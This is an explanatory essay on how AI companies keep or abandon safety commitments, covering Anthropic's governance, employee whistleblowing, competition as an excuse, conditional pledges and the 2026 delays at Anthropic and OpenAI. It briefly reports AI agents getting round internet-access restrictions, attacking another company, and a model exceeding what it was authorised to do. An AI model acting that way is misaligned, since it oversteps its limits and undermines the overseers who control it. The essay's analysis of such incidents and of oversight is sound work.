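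Critics reply that giving founders more votes protects the mission from investors but not from the founders themselves. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026, when it had no public shareholders. Jared Kaplan, one of its seven founders, defended the change, and nobody has shown that investors demanded it. The founders may have been right to drop the pledge, but giving them more votes would not have preserved it.

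Investors also sometimes want more caution than founders do. For years, shareholder activists at Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings. The company resisted them, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has a majority of the votes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic's seven founders share control, which should limit the harm one stubborn founder can do, but a shareholder with a good objection would have no more chance of outvoting them than one at Meta has of outvoting Zuckerberg.

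Suppliers can put pressure on a company even without votes or board seats. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. That is more than 13 years' revenue at the rate of its third-quarter sales. Anthropic has to earn the money to pay its suppliers, so they have reason to want new models on sale as soon as possible.

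The company can still afford to delay a model. It owes about $70 billion of that sum within 12 months, and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale raised about $79 billion more. Its existing models would also keep earning revenue during a delay. So Amodei has a point that the listing strengthened Anthropic's resolve, at least for a pause of months. But the contracts make a pause of several years harder than it would have been in 2023, when Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could stop.

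On balance, founder control protects well against a takeover but does little to check the founders. The trust is meant to provide that check, but it lacks one secure vote. The trust would become much stronger if most of the founders left, but Mowshowitz expects that to happen well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world.

### How xAI gave up its legal purpose

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing Nevada records, that the company had ended that status by 9 May 2024. xAI had not announced the change, and a year after it one of Musk's lawyers still described the company in a court filing as a public benefit corporation.

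The timing is awkward for Musk, who had sued OpenAI ten weeks earlier for betraying its mission. The episode shows that a company's legal purpose may mean little once the person in control no longer wants it. It doesn't weaken Musk's legal argument, since OpenAI had been a charity and xAI never was.

Anthropic would find it harder than xAI did to give up its PBC status, because Delaware's default rules require the board to propose the change before shareholders can approve it. The founders have enough votes to approve it, but the trust's three directors could stop it from reaching a vote if the seventh director joined them. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to tell its shareholders what they were voting on, so the change would at least be public.

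### What employees can do

Companies can't replace top AI researchers quickly, so a few hundred of them acting together may have more power than the board. OpenAI's staff used this power to bring back a leader, and Google's staff used it to get the company to let a military contract, Project Maven, lapse. Both groups asked for one specific thing that management could grant. It would be much harder to organise a threat to resign over something as vague as a drift away from the mission.

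An employee who owns shares in her company may lose money if it delays a product. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, The Tech Portal reports. An engineer with $2 million in shares could therefore sell up to $200,000 worth before tax, enough to live on for a while if she resigned in protest. But most of her wealth would still depend on the share price.

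In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he believed refusing would cost his family about 85 per cent of its wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

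Non-disparagement terms matter because resignations are one of the few ways the public learns that a pledge has failed, as happened when Jan Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team. Anthropic had also used them in some severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had never tied them to vested shares and wouldn't enforce them.

Resigning can also weaken a company's commitment to its mission. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so it loses the members most likely to complain. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how it was developing AI. They built a competitor with more elaborate safeguards, but OpenAI lost seven people who might have argued with Altman. It is hard to say whether their leaving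 made AI safer overall, since they also added another company to the race.

An employee who would rather stay and report a danger needs legal protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from speaking about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts.

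California's SB 53 grants part of what they wanted. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company can't punish them for going to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

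This would help an engineer on a testing team who discovers that her company skipped the 60-day test in its safety framework. She could report a breach of SB 53 without showing that a disaster was likely. Her report would also alert the attorney general, who otherwise may not find out about breaches, which is the main difficulty in enforcing that law. The engineer would have much less protection if she went to a newspaper.

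A colleague who designs chips or negotiates contracts probably doesn't qualify for these protections. SB 53 also doesn't help anyone whose complaint is that the founders now care about market share instead of humanity. If the company has broken no law and created no specific danger, an employee who makes that complaint in public has to rely on her contract, her savings and her colleagues' support.

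## Whether competition excuses a broken commitment

A company accused of abandoning its mission will probably answer that its rivals left it no choice. Jared Kaplan gave roughly that answer when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. According to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei had already claimed in a January 2026 essay that others would go ahead with powerful AI regardless. On this view, a careful company that stops alone merely hands the lead to a careless one.

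The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar predicament in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor health, needs money for his family but can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, though George opposes such research. The colleague points out that the research will go on without George, and that the man next in line for the job would pursue it with more zeal.

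George could defend taking the job by claiming that refusing would change nothing, that it would make the outcome worse, or that it would burden his family more than anyone can fairly ask. People who defend AI companies often treat these claims as one, but each needs different evidence, and the first two can't both be true. One important difference from Anthropic is that George hadn't promised anyone he would refuse.

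### Futility, danger and cost

A promise can bind even when keeping it makes no difference. If I promise a friend not to buy ivory, I can't excuse myself by saying that the shop would have sold it to someone else anyway. But the main purpose of a pledge to pause is to make people safer, and most of those who relied on it would presumably release the company if they agreed that pausing was useless. So a company that could show this would have a fairly good excuse.

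Amodei's own account of Anthropic's purpose makes it difficult to use competition as an excuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that good practices spread because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. He calls such effects "very strong" and says they work to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. If he's right, Anthropic's restraint isn't futile, and falling behind wouldn't end its influence. He could reply that rivals copy practices that help them recruit, and that nobody would copy a long pause. That may be true, but a company would need evidence before using it as an excuse.

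The claim that stopping would make things worse is more serious. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are both close to building a very powerful system. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the careful company gets there first and 20 per cent if the careless one does. The careful company has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If it keeps going, the overall risk is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%

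On these invented figures, if the company keeps its pledge and stops, the careless company wins and the risk nearly doubles, to 20 per cent.

However, the careless company may be careless partly because a rival is close behind. Without that pressure, it might spend another six months on testing. If that brought its risk below 11 per cent, the careful company would make everyone safer by stopping. The careful company also estimated the 5 per cent itself. If its real figure is 15 per cent, the risk from carrying on is 17 per cent, and stopping looks much less dangerous. Most developers presumably think they are the careful one, and some of them must be wrong.

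The calculation also assumes that a company that stops will lose to its competitors. A company three months ahead can wait six weeks and still be ahead, so the argument does not excuse refusing a delay shorter than the company's lead.

We don't usually expect people to ruin themselves to help strangers, so morality might not require a company to hold back if that would badly damage it, even if restraint would do some good. But we do expect people to keep expensive promises. I needn't give my neighbour £10,000, but I must if I promised it to her and she has hired a builder because of it. The prospect of ruin can sometimes cancel a promise. If keeping a lunch appointment would mean losing your house, you don't have to keep it, because neither of you had anything like that in mind when you made it. A company that promised to pause can't claim that losing ground to its rivals was similarly unforeseen.

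A company with a mission also has to ask whether falling behind its competitors would harm that mission. In a passage reprinted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Greg Brockman said that OpenAI's true mission was for AGI to go well, and that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If he meant that, falling to third place would be bad for OpenAI's shareholders, but it would be a failure of the mission only if the companies ahead were more dangerous, so the argument again depends on which company is the careful one.

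### A race that companies helped to start

A company that cites pressure from its rivals is usually putting pressure on them too. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence pushes others to race. Amodei partly agrees, conceding that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic isn't responsible for the whole race, since OpenAI and Google would have competed without it. But whenever it releases a better model, a manager at OpenAI has a new reason to cut a test short and can cite the competition from Anthropic as an excuse.

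Companies also foresaw a race. OpenAI worried about one in its 2018 Charter, and in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) it suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Anthropic made its pledge to pause four months later.

Suppose I promise to drive you to the airport and then get drunk. I'd be right not to drive, but I'd still have let you down. Similarly, competition might make it right for a company to break a pledge today without excusing the earlier choices that left it in that position. Such a company owes people an explanation of why it can't stop now, and it should also be doing what it can to make stopping possible.

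### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can make its commitment conditional. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes the "if-then commitments" AI companies were already making, under which a company adds a safeguard if its model reaches a certain ability. He considered them early and often vague, and thought companies should keep improving them. A company can meet that kind of condition by itself. A promise to slow down if rivals do the same depends on those rivals, but it directly addresses the problem of stopping alone.

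The table gives invented scores for how well a company and its rival do from each combination of choices.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | Company 4, rival 4 | Company 0, rival 5 |
| **Company races** | Company 5, rival 0 | Company 2, rival 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company scores higher by racing, and the same is true for the rival. So both race and get 2, though each would get 4 if both slowed down. Now suppose the company promises to slow down if and only if the rival does. The rival can no longer get 5 by racing while the company slows down. It gets 4 by slowing down and 2 by racing, so it slows down.

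This works only if the rival believes the promise and each company can see what the other is doing. In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in every leading company, which he called the key step for verifying any agreement on pace.

A company can also make a commitment conditional on something that will never happen. Suppose a company will slow down only if all five of its rivals do, and each is 80 per cent likely to agree. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about a third. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. Under Anthropic's current policy, one of its two duties to delay applies only if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that the model is safe, so one competitor that cannot is enough to release Anthropic from that duty. In June the newsletter Tech Trenches described an Anthropic promise of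 this type as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

Governments have also had trouble with promises that take effect only once others join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only when all 44 listed countries have ratified it, and thirty years later several still haven't. The Paris climate agreement needed only 55 countries that together produced 55 per cent of emissions, and it took effect in under a year. Even without the test ban in force, most countries with nuclear weapons have stopped testing them, so a conditional promise may do some good before it takes effect.

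An AI company could learn from the Paris agreement and promise to slow down if its two closest rivals did. It could let an outsider decide whether they had slowed down, since a company that wants to keep going has a motive to doubt it. It should also try to get them to slow down, just as someone who agrees to buy a house if the bank will lend her the money has to apply for the loan.

### What companies gave up in 2026

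In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without a human decision. Anthropic refused to drop either, putting at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*). The designation also threatened Anthropic's sales to other defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, though it said the agreement ruled out similar uses.

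Anthropic's refusal came in the same week that it dropped its general pledge to pause. It refused even though the Pentagon could buy AI from another company, which made the refusal futile by the logic of competition. A defender could say the cases differ, because a company that helps with mass surveillance does wrong directly, while a company that declines to pause only adds to a shared danger. Even so, Anthropic's leaders evidently don't always accept "someone else will do it" as an excuse, and they owe people an explanation of when they do.

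Anthropic also held its Mythos model back from general release from February to June. Amodei estimated in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Outsiders can't verify his estimate, since they can't know what would have happened otherwise. But Anthropic was still competing in September, when Alberto Romero's newsletter described frontier progress as dominated by two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

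In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It restarted that run on 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

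OpenAI had strong reasons of its own for these decisions. Its agents had attacked another company in July, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and regulation. The decisions are therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would slow down for the public's sake alone. They are better evidence about how much delay hurts a company, because OpenAI says it can't let itself fall behind, yet it chose to delay several times in three months. It also didn't stop for long, since by late November it was publishing measurements for a later model, GPT-6.2.

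On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Sam Altman described it as an agreement to establish safety standards and best practices. If every signatory pays for auditors, none of them loses much. But neither Altman nor Amodei describes the accord as limiting how fast anyone may develop AI, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown.

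### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He was worried by how much AI was speeding up its own development, and by the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out. Anthropic committed unconditionally only to admitting the evaluators, and left slowing down to a future agreement.

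Altman and Elon Musk both expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Chinese state media dismissed the proposal as an attempt to hold China back, though the American and Chinese governments have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. It isn't inconsistent for a company to develop AI as fast as the current rules allow while campaigning for stricter ones. But Amodei had written that AI companies "must slow the pace", and Anthropic could have slowed a little without waiting for an agreement.

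In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. He explained that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

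Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

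The 14-day rule probably won't slow Anthropic much, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. A 60-day rule could slow it much more. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, a newer model would often be ready before the 60-day wait for the last one ended.

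Amodei also asked for a law that would let the government block models that reach certain thresholds without matching safeguards. Anthropic had asked for less in private. The draft bill that leaked in October, as Tech Trenches describes it, would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If Anthropic says it can't slow down much without a law, people can fairly judge it by the laws it asks for.

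### Whether anyone can check the delay

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when it is satisfied and which research counts as safety work. But Tech Trenches also cites good evidence that the delay is real. In the prospectus it filed in October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could have exposed the company to lawsuits.

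Anthropic could settle much of the rest by letting the embedded evaluators publish the date when pretraining begins and check a log of which projects used a new model in its first 14 days. Amodei suggests in the essay that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but he doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days. Mowshowitz says the companies haven't given evaluators quite the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

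Deeper access allowed METR, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the speed-up, and attributed around 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that figure. METR relied on an index of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

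Six weeks is a small correction when progress runs at twice the old pace. Even if Anthropic made no progress in that time, the other 46 weeks of the year would yield roughly as much as 92 weeks did before. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well. Six weeks gives him at most about a ninth of the time he hoped for.

METR's finding also makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that others are forcing it to race. Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. Its policy on delays covers models that could produce roughly two years of AI progress in one year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If so, Anthropic's promise to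 delay now depends almost entirely on its judgement of its competitors.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this makes the report harder to check. But in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He is using the competition argument to defend secrecy. It is more convincing here than as a defence of racing, since a published shortcut would help careless companies. The redactions also mean that the public has to take METR's word for the most important evidence.

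Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened on 30 November and closed 15.9 per cent up, at $106.45. But MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track the indexes to buy. Rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had also spread over the weekend, and some investors already knew about the delay because the prospectus had mentioned it. The price rise is no evidence that the delay hurt Anthropic, but it doesn't prove that the delay did no harm.

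### OpenAI's statement of the same day

OpenAI published its own statement on 30 November. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and wanted developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They said the pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", and that they kept having to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. They wanted shared standards so that more cautious companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

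They also suggested that companies might measure one another's progress by perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own figures a week earlier. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model, on a scale where lower is better. Companies usually keep these numbers secret because competitors can use them to judge where a developer stands, so OpenAI gave something up by publishing them.

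A conditional commitment needs a trigger that several companies can measure, such as perplexity. But perplexity is hard to compare between companies that divide up text differently, and it reflects only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, though it is almost three years newer and far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, but hasn't proposed a number, a date or anyone to enforce the limit.

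Anthropic adopted a modest delay on its own and can end it whenever it is satisfied. OpenAI's proposal could be much stricter, but it binds nobody until others agree. Neither company offered to slow down by a stated amount if the other did. That would have been the most obvious promise, since they lead the field, although competition law might require them to get the government's permission first.

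### Which claims the evidence tests

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed valuable models, and Anthropic turned down military work, without ruining themselves. A company that now says it can't afford a delay of several weeks will need to explain why it is different. But companies choose the delays they can afford, and nobody tried a pause of a year or more, which Holden Karnofsky feared the old policy would require, so we can only guess what one would cost.

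The evidence on whether one company's restraint is futile is mixed. OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators, so companies sometimes copy restraint, at least when it demands little of them. But Meta was speeding up while OpenAI paused in August, and no company is known to have delayed a training run because a rival had done so. The theory in Amodei's essay, that restraint spreads, can be fairly tested. If he is right, OpenAI or Google should adopt its own waiting period within the next few months.

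None of this evidence can test the claim that a catastrophe would be more likely if one company stopped while others continued. The delays were mostly shorter than the gaps between companies, so they didn't clearly give another company the lead. Even if one had, we'd need to know how the new leader would have behaved with a rival still close behind. Evaluators inside several companies could partly answer this by recording whether one company tests its models for longer, or less carefully, when another pauses.
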